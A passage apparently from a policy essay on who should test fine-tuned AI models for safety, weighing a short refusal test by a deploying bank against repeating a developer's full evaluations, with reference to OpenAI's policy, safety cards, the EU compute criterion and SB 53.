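The need for expertise is a larger burden. Someone has to choose requests that suit the product, check whether the judge is making mistakes, and decide what to do about a bad result. Thorough tests of biological or hacking ability need specialists whom most banks don't employ. Requiring the bank to run a short refusal test would be much easier to justify than requiring it to repeat all the developer's evaluations.

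If a developer fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, it could run the short test before switching on each new version. OpenAI's policy lists offering fine-tuning, or releasing a model's weights, among the changes that may require a new assessment. But that is a single assessment of the decision to let people modify the model, not a test of each version they make. When people download the weights, the developer never sees the versions they make from them. With the safety cards described earlier, whoever fine-tunes the model would be responsible for updating its safety information, but neither the EU's compute criterion nor SB 53 would require the bank to write a card.
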